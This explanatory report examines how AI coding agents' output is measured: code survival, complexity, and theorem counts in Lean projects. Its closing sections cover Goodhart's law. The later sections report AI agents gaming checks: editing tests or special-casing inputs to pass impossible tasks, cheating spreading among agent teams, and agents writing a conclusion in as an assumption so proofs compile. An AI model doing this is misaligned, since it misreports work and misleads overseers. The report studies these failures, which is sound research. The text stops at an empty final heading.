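The simplest way to calculate survival is to divide the number of added lines that are still unchanged after a given time by the total number added. The new feature in the invented example adds 280 lines, and if 250 of them are unchanged 10 days after the merge, 89% have survived. The calculation is harder for code merged shortly before the data end. Suppose an analyst also follows a second change of 120 lines but has only 10 days of data for it, after which 110 of the lines are unchanged.

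Across both changes, 360 of 400 lines, or 90%, survive the first 10 days. The analyst then drops the second change because nobody knows what happened to it next. Of the 250 remaining lines from the new feature, 200, or 80%, survive the next 10 days. The estimated survival over 20 days is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Counting all 110 dropped lines as surviving would give 77.5%, which is too high.

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* that agents' code changed sooner than people's. They studied about 110,000 pull requests, collected from June to August 2025, from five agents and a human comparison group. To measure how long code survived, they took 1,560 commits from each group's merged pull requests and compared the added lines with a later commit within three days, one week and three weeks.

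Nearly half of the human commits still had all their added lines after three days, a higher share than for any agent. The differences were statistically significant but small. In a random pair of one human commit and one agent commit, the human commit would survive better more often than the agent commit would, by 5 to 14 percentage points.

Commit size could explain part of this difference, because a larger commit has more lines that might later change. The median pull request in the sample changed about 60 lines when a person opened it and 376 when Claude Code did. If every line had an independent 1% chance of changing, 55% of 60-line additions would remain unchanged, but only 2% of 376-line ones would. Real changes come in clusters, so the true effect is much weaker, but it still puts agents that make large commits at a disadvantage.

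Popescu and colleagues also began tracking the code at the first commit with real content, rather than at the merge, so some of the later changes may be corrections made during review. Their churn rate includes new lines in the same files, so adding to an agent's code can count as reworking it. The agents' pull requests came more often from repositories that no one had starred, many of which are probably personal projects whose owners rewrite code freely. The researchers balanced the survival sample by popularity but did not compare people and agents within the same repository.

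In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 established repositories for at least five months after each merge and found no sign that agents' code was shorter-lived than humans'. When pull requests were weighted equally, a line from an agent was 17% less likely than a line from a human to change at any given moment (95% confidence interval 7% to 25%). When lines were weighted equally, the difference was not significant.

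Rahman and colleagues give an example of why the weighting matters. In it, a repository has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the added lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), the same researchers then tested how much the result depends on such choices. They ran 88 analyses of lines from the same repositories, varying how they tracked lines, compared projects and calculated uncertainty. Code from supervised agents, mostly Copilot, changed sooner than human code only when the researchers counted blocks of neighbouring lines and tracked them by line number.

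The result for Devin depended on whether the researchers treated every line as independent. When they did, Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across repositories. But one commit can alter thousands of lines at once, so those lines are closer to one piece of evidence than to thousands. When the researchers allowed for this, only three analyses still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

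The evidence therefore suggests that most code written by agents is not disposable, at least for code that established projects accepted in 2025. It also partly reflects people's work. In a check of 325 of the agents' merged pull requests, 22% contained substantial changes by both an agent and a person, and in another 6% a person had made all the substantial changes.

### Useful deletions and unused survivors

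Long survival isn't always good. After the renaming in the invented example, 600 lines no longer count as surviving, although the program works exactly as before. Replacing 500 lines of repetitive code with 50 clear ones also lowers survival, but probably makes the project better. When Bill Atkinson removed 2,000 lines from Apple's graphics code, he would have lowered the survival figures of whoever wrote them.

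Code can also last because nobody uses it. An unused feature gets no bug reports or change requests, so all of its code may survive for years. Developers may also leave confusing code alone for fear of breaking something. But a busy payment page may change every week because the company keeps improving it.

The reason for a change is more informative than its date. In *Will It Survive?*, bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that altered agents' code and 32.5% of those that altered human code, and the shares for other reasons were similarly close. This suggests that developers weren't mainly repairing agents' mistakes. Such comparisons depend on classifying commits accurately. In the later analysis by Rahman and colleagues, sorting commits by keywords suggested that people changed Devin's code for different reasons than human code, but sorting by hand did not confirm this. Revert rates are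 an even narrower measure, and the rate fell slightly at the company that ordered its engineers to double output.

### Warnings and complexity

Code can work and stay in a project while making the project harder to change. SonarQube, a widely used code analysis program, measures this partly through cognitive complexity, a score that adds points for loops and conditions, and more when one sits inside another. For example, a loop adds 1 point and a condition inside it adds 2, because a reader has to keep both in mind.

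In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), Agarwal, He and Vasilescu of Carnegie Mellon University used SonarQube to study open-source projects before and after their first pull request from an agent. They compared each project with similar ones that had not adopted agents. They separated projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from those that already used an AI code editor.

| Measure | Agent was the first AI tool | AI editor came first |
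|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

Averaging the two groups gives the study's headline figures, an 18% rise in warnings and a 39% rise in complexity. The researchers adjusted for project size, because bigger projects have more of both. In the second group, complexity also rose without any increase in lines added, so growth alone probably doesn't explain the rise.

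The result still does not clearly show that agents were the cause. In the second group, complexity was already significantly higher than in the comparison projects two months before adoption. Something else, such as a difficult new feature, may have made the code more complicated and also led developers to try an agent. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge these early differences as a limitation. The second group is also small, at 117 projects, with only 73 for comparison.

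Higher complexity matters mainly if it slows later work or causes faults, and this study measured neither directly. An earlier study of projects that adopted Cursor offers some evidence of a slowdown. Development sped up at first, but the gain soon faded. Warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 41%, and the study linked these increases to slower development afterwards.

The rise in complexity also seems to depend on how a team works. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) returned to the Carnegie Mellon data and checked whether each repository contained shared files of instructions for AI tools, such as coding rules. Among projects where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% in those without such files and by 27% in those with them. Commits rose by roughly a third in both groups, so counting commits would not have revealed the difference.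 Teams that write down rules for an agent may also test and review more carefully, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues do not claim that the files themselves kept the code simpler.

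## Lines, missing proofs and faithful statements in machine-checked mathematics

Lean's check is much stronger evidence than passing tests, but counts of agents' mathematical work can still mislead. Agents can prove many theorems that mean less than they seem to, or that nobody else can build on.

### What Lean checks

Formalising mathematics means writing it in a language such as Lean, whose kernel checks the proofs. What a proof establishes depends on the definitions in its statement and on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean relies on the same three standard axioms, but anyone can add another in a single line. An author marks a missing proof with the keyword "sorry", and Lean records the gap as an extra axiom. One command lists every axiom behind a theorem, including those its lemmas use, so a reader can find both added axioms and missing proofs.

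The kernel cannot check faithfulness, which is whether a formal statement says the same thing as the mathematics it stands for. Suppose a textbook says that the sum of two even numbers is even. Both of these Lean theorems compile, with no sorry and no added axiom:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : Nat) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := ha.add hb

theorem sum_even_weak (a b : Nat) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b)
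    (h : Even (a + b)) : Even (a + b) := h
```

The brackets hold the assumptions, the conclusion comes just before `:=`, and the proof comes after it. The first theorem matches the textbook. The second also assumes, as `h`, that the sum is even, so it proves only that the sum is even if it is even. A count of proved theorems includes both.

Mistakes about the kind of number involved are harder to notice. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of formalising "3/2 = 1.5". If an agent doesn't say that the numbers are fractions or reals, Lean treats them as natural numbers. Division then rounds down, and the agent ends up proving 3/2 = 1. A faulty definition is worse, because every statement that uses it can look right.

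### Five counts

Reports on Lean projects mostly use the following counts.

| Count | What it includes | How it can improve without real progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | Lines of Lean code in the project | Two agents prove the same lemma separately |
| Declarations | Named definitions, lemmas and theorems | An agent gives new names to things that already have one |
| Remaining sorries | Missing proofs marked in the code | An agent turns the missing step into an assumption |
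| Added axioms | Unproved statements beyond the three standard axioms | An agent moves an axiom into a theorem's assumptions |
| Target theorems proved | Results from a list drawn up in advance that now have proofs | An agent proves a weaker version of a target |

Lines and declarations measure volume, and sorries and added axioms measure visible gaps. The number of targets proved is usually the most informative of the five measures, because the list of targets comes from the mathematics rather than from what the agents wrote. It still depends on who chose the targets and who checked that each formal statement matches its source.

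### Why missing proofs rise and fall

Projects often add sorries while making progress, so the count alone is an unreliable measure of progress. People commonly write the statements first and leave the proofs for later, so that others can see what remains to be done. Suppose a file contains one theorem whose whole proof is a sorry. An agent proves that the theorem follows from four lemmas and leaves a sorry in each lemma. The count has risen from one to four, although the project is closer to a complete proof.

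*SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collected missing proofs, which Lean users mark with the word `sorry`, from 78 public Lean projects to test how well AI systems could fill them in. The paper also plots the number of sorries over time in one project, a formalisation of Carleson's theorem about Fourier series. The number jumped whenever contributors added a new section without proofs, then fell gradually as they supplied them. The same count would therefore suggest rapid progress if measured only over the weeks after a jump, but a setback if the weeks before and after the jump were compared.

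One sorry can also take far more work to fill than another. A January 2026 collection had 5,663 sorries, 30% of them from a single repository of formalised conjectures. In a sample of 1,000, Lean's standard automated commands filled 8.4% without any language model. Other sorries are open research problems, and nobody knows how many of the statements are false and so impossible to prove. The best AI system in the test filled 30.3% of the sample, and all the methods together filled 35.7%, but the models date from 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

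Letson and colleagues count a gap as filled only if the file compiles, the number of sorries falls by exactly one, and the remaining gaps stay the same. This works well for a benchmark because it stops a system from moving the difficulty elsewhere. It would be a bad rule for running a project, since it would reject the useful step of splitting one hard theorem into four easier lemmas.

### RepoProver's 340 targets

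Meta's RepoProver system formalised a textbook on algebraic combinatorics in a week, producing about 130,000 lines and 5,900 declarations in 52 files. Gloeckle and colleagues did not want to "mistake activity for achievement", so they measured progress against 340 definitions and theorems from the book. A language model picked these targets and left out lemmas that served only as steps in a proof. The project eventually formalised all 340.

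That makes about 17 declarations for each target. Many of the extra ones were necessary, because a long proof needs lemmas that the book leaves implicit, but some were not. Agents had instructions to leave out results that the book only cited, but they sometimes set out to prove them anyway. Once one agent had written down such a statement, the system treated the missing proof as a task and assigned it to other agents. A formula for counting domino tilings led them to begin formalising two further bodies of theory that the targets didn't need.

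Lines and declarations grew at a roughly constant rate over the week, so neither count showed how much of the work was useful. The researchers had created a type of agent to track progress on the targets and keep the other agents working on them, but it only partly succeeded, and the cleanup had to wait for new instructions.

Several agents defined the same things independently. Three chapters each had their own definition of an N-partition, a kind of list of whole numbers, and all three definitions were equivalent. Agents then wrote a shared definition to replace them, and two of the chapters switched to it. The third had 8,000 lines of code built around its own definition, so an agent proved that definition equivalent to the shared one and left both in place.

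A more serious problem involved the Bender–Knuth involution, a procedure for rearranging tables of numbers that takes the textbook five pages to define. Agents wrote two definitions of it, and both were wrong. One skipped a step that pairs up entries, and the other paired some entries in the wrong direction. Agents still proved the lemmas that happened to be true of a faulty definition, which raised the number of proved lemmas. When a lemma was false, they left comments and counterexamples but did not trace the fault back to the definitions. The failed proofs were more useful than the successful ones because they were evidence that a definition was wrong.

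Other agents reviewed every proposed change for agreement with the book and for code quality, and the researchers checked some key statements by hand. Gloeckle and colleagues are confident in the result overall, but accept that individual statements may not be faithful. The project cost roughly $100,000, or about $300 per target.

### AutoformBot's 26 textbooks

*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up project involving some of the same researchers and a more tightly organised system, AutoformBot. The system produced more than 45,000 declarations from 26 open-access textbooks. It completed none of the books, and the researchers stopped work on each one when further successes became too expensive. The table shows four of the books and the total. Line counts exclude comments and blank lines.

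| Textbook | Targets formalised | Lines | Lines per formalised target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Analysis | 175 of 177 (98.9%) | 2,224 | 13 |
| Number Theory I | 460 of 576 (79.9%) | 54,760 | 119 |
| Buildings | 44 of 74 (59.5%) | 48,809 | 1,109 |
| Lie Groups | 74 of 185 (40.0%) | 50,594 | 684 |
| All 26 books | 2,855 of 4,007 (71.3%) | 483,918 | 169 |

The book on Lie groups, which are continuous families of symmetries, took nearly 23 times as many lines as the one on real analysis and yielded fewer than half as many targets. Mathlib, the main Lean library, already covers real analysis well, so many targets in that book probably needed only a short proof from existing results. For Lie groups, agents first had to write much of the groundwork. The line count depends heavily on how much Mathlib was missing, and a low count can mean that an agent made good use of existing results.

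Targets are not a uniform unit either. One of the 26 books and the textbook that RepoProver formalised are both about algebraic combinatorics, but the first has 39 targets and the second has 340. The two systems worked from different books and drew up their lists of targets separately, so completing 37 of the 39 is not directly comparable with completing all 340.

The figure of 2,855 also depends on what counts as success. A target counts if its statement is faithful and its own proof uses no improper sorry or axiom. If that proof relies on another target whose proof is missing, only the other target counts as a failure. Agents could also assume a result as an axiom if the textbook didn't prove it. The 71.3% is the share of targets with a sound proof of their own, and some of those proofs rest on results that nobody has yet proved in Lean. This measure is reasonable for tracking work, because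 otherwise one missing lemma would make every result that depends on it count as a failure, but a reader could easily take the percentage for a stronger claim.

Three language-model judges graded each target for faithfulness, proof soundness and code quality. They could query a map of which declarations depend on which, since an agent can put a gap several lemmas away from the theorem it affects. Human experts inspected one of the 26 books and broadly agreed with the judges, which supports the grading but is a small check. Rammal and colleagues also say that the code is still worse overall than experts' code.

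### One sorry and 114 unfinished targets

The clearest evidence that a sorry count can mislead comes from a project on MIP* = RE, a theorem in quantum complexity theory about what a referee can verify by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had agents formalise one of the main results used in its proof in 63 days. The result is that if two provers nearly always pass a test of whether their answers come from a suitable polynomial, their behaviour must be close to that of provers who do use one. The finished library had 126,367 lines in 337 files, all written by agents under human supervision, and its main branch had 1,793 commits.

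The project kept a blueprint, a document that links each claim in the original paper to Lean declarations and records how the claims depend on one another. On 29 April 2026, only one sorry remained, in the main theorem, but 114 of the blueprint's 283 target declarations were not fully formalised. The sorry count stayed at one for the next 335 commits. By 8 May the blueprint had grown to 672 target declarations, with 292 unfinished, because the work kept exposing missing steps.

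Many lemmas compiled without a `sorry` because agents had written the hard part in as an assumption. Each lemma was true, but anyone who used it had to prove the assumption first. An early version of the main theorem did the same thing as `sum_even_weak`. It took its own conclusion as an input, in a bundle of assumptions, and its one-line proof returned that conclusion.

Other statements were empty in less obvious ways. One lemma was supposed to show that, given a quantum measurement, there is a simpler one close to it. The first formal version required only that some measurement of the simpler kind exist, with no connection to the original, and an agent supplied a trivial one on an unrelated one-dimensional space. Another result was supposed to show that two expressions were equal, but an agent had defined the first as the second, which made the equality true by definition.

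Agents and people then compared the formal statements with the paper and corrected the ones that no longer matched it. This reopened proofs that had seemed complete, and the number of sorries rose from one to a peak of ten. On 8 May, the project rejected a pull request that would have removed the last sorry by adding two unproved assumptions to the main theorem. Its rule was that a visible gap is better than an unfaithful statement. The project removed the final sorry on 23 May, but 23 target declarations were still unfinished. It completed them later that day.

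The comparison also turned up mistakes in the paper itself. The parameter k, which controls how many sample points the proof uses, must be at least 400 times a certain product, but the paper required only that k be at least as large as that product. The paper also allowed k to be zero, which makes the theorem false in one case. Several intermediate error bounds were wrong, although the main conclusion still holds. Finding such mistakes is useful work, but none of the five counts includes it.

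Of the 21,651 review comments and reports on the project, 55% concerned the mathematics and its agreement with the paper. One of the paper's authors also checked the main theorem and went through the definitions beneath it with the project team, down to Lean's basic building blocks. A blueprint is an imperfect measure because people and agents can mark something complete too early, and this project had to withdraw some of its markings. But in April the blueprint showed that much work remained, while the sorry count did not.

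### Auditing what the theorems say

An outside audit can catch problems that a project's own reviewers miss. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent formalise a textbook on solving differential equations numerically, a subject that Mathlib barely covers. They then used language models to judge whether the result was faithful (which they call semantic correctness), whether it used Mathlib where it could (Mathlib reuse), and whether its files used each other's results instead of repeating them (cross-file reuse).

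Meek and colleagues applied the same audit to the published output of RepoProver and of M2F, another system that formalises mathematical texts. The same kinds of unfaithful statement recurred across the three. Some theorems omitted part of a multi-part result. Others added assumptions that weakened the result or restricted a parameter, as would happen if a theorem about every positive whole number were stated only for the number two. All of these compile in Lean, and they conclude that measures based on compilation substantially overstate quality.

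For RepoProver, "340 of 340" is therefore firm evidence that Lean accepted a proof for every target, but weaker evidence that every target matches the textbook. Reviewer agents, which were language models, had already compared the statements with the book, but their review did not settle whether the two matched. The audit also used language models, which can err the other way by marking a statement as too weak when it is only phrased differently or when a lemma elsewhere in the project supplies the missing part.

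Unfaithful statements do occur, but how often is much less certain. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated audit by Bourigault and colleagues that judged only about 43% of proved statements faithful. The rate probably varies a lot with the system, the subject and how strict the judge is, so it would be a mistake to apply 43% to RepoProver or any other project.

### Narrowing what a person has to check

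If automated judges are imperfect, people have to read at least some of the statements, but nobody can read 5,900 declarations closely. Lean Atlas identifies which declarations people need to read to check a given theorem. It relies on a difference between statements and proofs. If a theorem's statement is faithful and the kernel has accepted its proof, people can know the theorem is true without reading the lemmas inside the proof. But a mistake in a definition that appears in the statement changes the theorem's meaning.

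The tool starts from the chosen theorem and collects every declaration in the project that its statement mentions, then whatever those declarations depend on, and so on. For a definition, it follows everything the definition uses, because the content of a definition affects its meaning. For a theorem, it follows only the statement, not the proof. It always adds any axioms in the project. For `sum_even`, a person would have to check the meaning of "even", but not the lemma that proves the result.

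Yanahama and Sannai tested this on six projects. The average reductions come from between five and nine theorems in each.

| Project | Subject | Average reduction in declarations to check |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeNumberTheoremAnd | How prime numbers are distributed | over 99% |
| Carleson | Fourier series | 96.2% |
| Brownian Motion | Random processes | 94.4% |
| PhysLib | Theoretical physics | 69.0% |
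| FLT | Fermat's Last Theorem | 59.8% |
| XMSS | Digital signatures | 27.3% |

The main Carleson theorem depends on 1,963 declarations, but a reader has to check only five to understand its statement. The reduction is much smaller for XMSS, a project about the security of digital signatures, because most of its content is in definitions that build on one another.

These percentages count declarations, not hours of checking. One subtle definition can take longer to check than 50 routine lemmas, and the few declarations left to check are likely to be the harder ones. The method also assumes that Mathlib's definitions are correct, which is reasonable for a library that so many people use and review. It gives no assurance about the declarations it leaves out, so anyone who later wants to use one of those lemmas for its own sake has to check it separately.

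On Prove2Me, a platform where anyone can contribute proofs with an AI agent, people approve a project's main theorem, the definitions it needs and a few milestone lemmas before the project opens. Agents may then add any other lemmas. To help people who don't read Lean, an agent that has access only to the formal code translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the original informal statement. This makes checking much easier, but it depends on the agent translating the code as written rather than giving the usual version of such a theorem.

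### A complete proof under expert review

A theorem can be faithfully stated and fully proved while its code is of little use to anyone else. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) documents one such case, from the first line of code to a second expert review. The project was a proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, from algebraic geometry. Cohomology groups measure what stops local information about a space from fitting together globally. Under the theorem, for a broad class of spaces, these groups are zero in every degree above the space's dimension.

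The researchers wrote the formal statement themselves, using only definitions from Mathlib, so the agent, Claude Code, could not make the theorem trivially true by choosing a convenient definition. They then gave the agent a proof from a standard textbook to follow. It produced a formal proof of about 5,000 lines with no sorries after nine active days, between 27 March and 4 April 2026. A specialised proving system called Aristotle helped with some lemmas.

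Partway through, a rise in the sorry count made the project look as if it were collapsing, although the agent had begun to fix its main problem. Lean limits how much computation it spends on a declaration, and some of the agent's proofs ran over the limit. The agent raised the limit, at one point to 64 times the default, and for several days the project would not compile reliably. One of the researchers eventually told the agent to keep going until everything compiled within the default limit. When the agent removed the higher limits, the number of sorries jumped from 3 to 24. It recovered by splitting the large proofs into smaller named lemmas and storing some results that Lean had been recomputing.

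One of the two researchers, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the finished proof as if it were a contribution to a library. Its overall structure was right, and the pair call it remarkable that an agent could write such a proof from a theorem statement and a textbook argument. But the agent had also introduced 62 definitions, and the expert judged that only one was done properly. That one describes how a closed part of a space sits inside the whole. Mathlib already had the equivalent for open parts, and the agent had probably copied the pattern.

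Many of the other 61 were too narrow. The agent defined a certain construction only for abelian groups, although it also makes sense for rings and other structures, so anyone who needed the general version would have to start again or prove how the two are related. Some definitions only renamed things, such as one that stood for "n is less than the dimension of X", which is just as easy to write out. Such names cause problems because Lean's automated tools look for expressions of a particular form and fail to recognise the same expression under a new name. Another definition duplicated one in Mathlib, under a long name that referred to three unrelated concepts.

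The agents, by now Claude and Codex, spent about two weeks working through the expert's comments, and the same expert reviewed the result.

| Part of the code | First version | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| File organisation | Confusing names and no clear order | Fixed |
| Theorem statements | Mostly too specific to reuse | Agents made every change requested but found almost no others |
| Proofs | Long and hard to follow | Better, though some files were still bad |
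| Basic lemmas about cohomology | None, so each proof went back to the definition | Collected in one file, but cluttered with lemmas for single uses |
| Definitions | One in 62 done properly | No noticeable improvement |

The agents did well when a request had a clear end point. For instance, they had stated several theorems only for sequences built in a certain way, although the theorems were true of a much larger class. When the expert pointed this out, the agents generalised them without trouble, even where it meant rewriting a lot of code. They did badly when they had to anticipate what future users would need. When asked for a set of basic lemmas about cohomology, they added a new one each time they needed it for a proof, and ended up with a file of almost 800 lines. A person would have tried to find a few general properties from which the rest follow. The agents came closer to Mathlib's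 standard with dimension, a much simpler concept.

Line counts were not much help in judging the cleanup. In one phase, the agents were rewarded for shortening the code as long as it still compiled. They removed real repetition, but they could shorten a file without improving its definitions, which were the most serious problem and remained so as the line count fell.

This evidence comes from one project and one expert, who was also an author of the study and knew which version was which. No one reviewed a comparable human-written project in the same way, which matters because expert reviewers can be very strict. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. A new human contributor to Mathlib would surely get some definitions wrong too, although probably not 61 out of 62. The contrast between the parts that improved and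 the parts that didn't is more convincing than the exact count, because the same expert judged both versions. Models have also advanced since the spring of 2026, and the study can't show whether newer ones choose better definitions.

None of the expert's complaints casts doubt on the theorem. Its statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, so under Lean Atlas's rule the theorem would be the only declaration to check. All 62 of the agent's definitions belong to the proof. Readers can therefore be completely certain that the main result is true even if those definitions are bad, and a project can score very well on faithfulness but very badly on reuse.

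### Whether a proof has to be reusable

Ilin and Nugent ask whether a formalisation has any value if nobody can effectively build on it. They argue that mathematics is cumulative. Anyone who wants to use a lemma written with an awkward definition has to prove that the definition matches the usual one, then transfer every relevant result. This is often harder than starting again. On that view, most of the 5,000 lines in their own project helped prove one theorem but added little formal mathematics that others could use.

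They also say that a large store of such generated results could be helpful even if no person would want to read it, because an agent can search thousands of overly specific lemmas for the one it needs. Prove2Me works partly on this principle. Chen and colleagues complain that most Lean projects are tangles of interdependent files that make it hard to extract a single result. Their platform instead stores each theorem as a separate item that agents can search for and import.

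Search solves only part of the problem. An agent can use a lemma stated entirely in Mathlib's terms as soon as it finds it, but a lemma stated with one of the agent's own 61 poor definitions still needs the same translation. Duplicate definitions add to this work, since a search may return three definitions of an N-partition, each with its own lemmas. Agents will get faster at translating between them, which should reduce the time spent on translation, but each new duplicate increases it.

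The MIP* = RE library is good evidence that other people can build on agents' work. Its creators imported it into a second project, on another ingredient of the same theorem, and Thomas Vidick has since used it to complete a fully verified proof of MIP* = RE. But that library had already undergone months of supervised work, in which agents merged duplicate constructions and people checked the important definitions. AutoformBot's libraries have not had such work. Rammal and colleagues formalised each textbook separately and say that people will probably have to help make the results compatible with each other and with Mathlib.

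Tau Ceti, a community project, tries to plan for reuse from the start. Chen and colleagues describe its goal as a library of foundational mathematics, written by AI, that extends Mathlib. The project does not accept frontier results, such as those in recent research papers, and every roadmap has to connect with material already in Mathlib or Tau Ceti. People are responsible for the plan and AI for the code. This division of labour suits the strengths and weaknesses that Ilin and Nugent found, as long as people specify the definitions as well as the theorems. Otherwise agents would have to choose the definitions, which is the task they handled worst.

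A formal proof of a research result is useful even if nobody ever imports its code, because it establishes that the result is true, and writing it can expose errors in the published version, as happened with MIP* = RE. The claim that an unusable proof has little value is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is much more convincing for textbooks. Mathematicians already know that the theorems in a standard textbook are true, so most of the reason to formalise them is to give later projects something to build on.

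For those projects, a better measure than lines or declarations would be how often later work uses what the agents wrote. This is fairly easy to calculate in Lean, which can list the declarations each proof depends on. After a year, an analyst could count how many of a library's definitions appear in proofs outside the original project. A new library would score zero at first however good it was, so in the meantime expert review of its definitions is probably the best available guide.

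## How scores rise without useful work

A measure that tracks useful work can stop doing so once people or agents have a reason to raise it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces Goodhart's law to this remark.

### Selecting for error

Part of the law applies even when no one is dishonest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the simplest model, in which a measured score is the true value plus random error. Choosing the highest score then favours attempts with lucky errors as well as good attempts. In this invented example, an agent makes six attempts at a task and its developer keeps the one with the highest score.

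| Attempt | True value | Error | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | −4 | 66 |
| B | 64 | +3 | 67 |
| C | 62 | +12 | 74 |
| D | 55 | −6 | 49 |
| E | 57 | −8 | 49 |
| F | 52 | +3 | 55 |

The errors add up to zero, so the scores are right on average. But the developer keeps C and throws away A, the best attempt. C scores 14 points above the average attempt and is worth only 2 points more.

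Picking the highest score from more attempts overstates the chosen attempt's true value by more. Suppose true values and errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score among 10 attempts will be about 22 points above average, and 11 of those points will be error. Among 1,000 attempts, it will be about 46 points above average, with 23 points of error. Selection still helps here, because the true value of the chosen attempt also rises.

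Selecting the highest-scoring attempt can do harm if some scoring errors are enormous. Suppose one attempt in 100 cheats, gets a perfect score and is worthless. A developer who keeps the best of 10 attempts will get a cheat about 10% of the time, and one who keeps the best of 1,000 almost always will. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the link between measure and goal weakens very slowly when errors follow a bell curve. When extreme errors are much more common, the two can become negatively correlated among the top candidates. Selecting fewer than about the top 14% can then be counterproductive, even if the overall correlation is 0.99.

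The same problem affects agents that test changes to themselves and keep those that seem to help, as *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) explains. Suppose a change really lowers a score by one point, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point. The change will look helpful about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to raise the score by half a point on average.

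### People, agents and evaluators

People may respond to a target by doing whatever it counts, but they don't always. At the company that ordered its engineers to double their merged pull requests, He and colleagues found that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests also contained proportionally more features and bug fixes, so engineers had not simply turned to routine changes.

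Agents can learn during training to raise a score without doing useful work, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earned a high score, including exploiting a flaw in the grading. Researchers call this reward hacking. A prompt that tells an agent to make every test pass can have a similar effect on a single task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found substantially higher rates of reward hacking in models that had gone through reinforcement learning, although this association does not prove that the training caused the difference.

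Evaluators can make an agent look better by choosing which measure to report after they see the results. If an agent has no effect, and an analyst checks ten unrelated measures that each have a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. There is little direct evidence of how often evaluators choose a measure this way. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists five widely used versions of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems in Lean, and reports that papers often don't specify which one they used. Evaluators could therefore pick the version that gives the best score, though this doesn't prove that anyone has. They can easily avoid the problem by publishing the measure and the benchmark version before they see any results.

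### How each measure can rise

| Measure | How it rises without useful work | A sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | Padding, or copying in existing code | Large blocks that match code elsewhere |
| Files touched | Edits the task doesn't need | The program works the same without them |
| Issues closed | Splitting one request into several issues, or closing an issue too early | Duplicate and reopened issues |
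| Pull requests merged | Small, safe changes in place of more useful ones | Old, difficult issues stay open |
| Resolution rate | Writing code that handles only the tested cases, or altering the tests | A lower pass rate on tests the agent hasn't seen |
| Theorems proved | Added axioms, altered definitions or weakened statements | A difference from the statement somebody wrote beforehand |

Each sign can also have an innocent cause. A project may copy in a library for good reasons, and a maintainer may close an issue believing the bug is gone. This makes it hard to measure how often people or agents inflate the first four counts on purpose. The evidence on tests and proofs is much better, because researchers can set tasks that agents can pass only by breaking the rules.

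### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and uses a model to change the tests so that they contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both the correct answer and the wrong one. The researchers discarded any altered SWE-bench task whose tests the original human fix could still pass.

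Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. They had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. When Claude models cheated, they mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including code that checked for the tested inputs.

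These rates measure how often agents cheat when they can't pass honestly, a situation that may also arise on a real project with a faulty test. They don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary work, where an honest pass is usually possible. The models are also more than a year old.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used newer models to study how cheating spreads on shared work. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents (each a separate run of a model) programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Of the agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone.

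Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, while the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

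Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission. A cheat also shows other agents a method that works, which would explain why they copied rejected ones. On a real project, it would therefore make sense to remove a rejected cheat from what other agents read, as well as blocking the merge.

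Cheating varied greatly between models. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. Cheating also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents who went on to a second problem cheated on it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show how cheating spreads more clearly than how often it starts.

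### Looking up the answer

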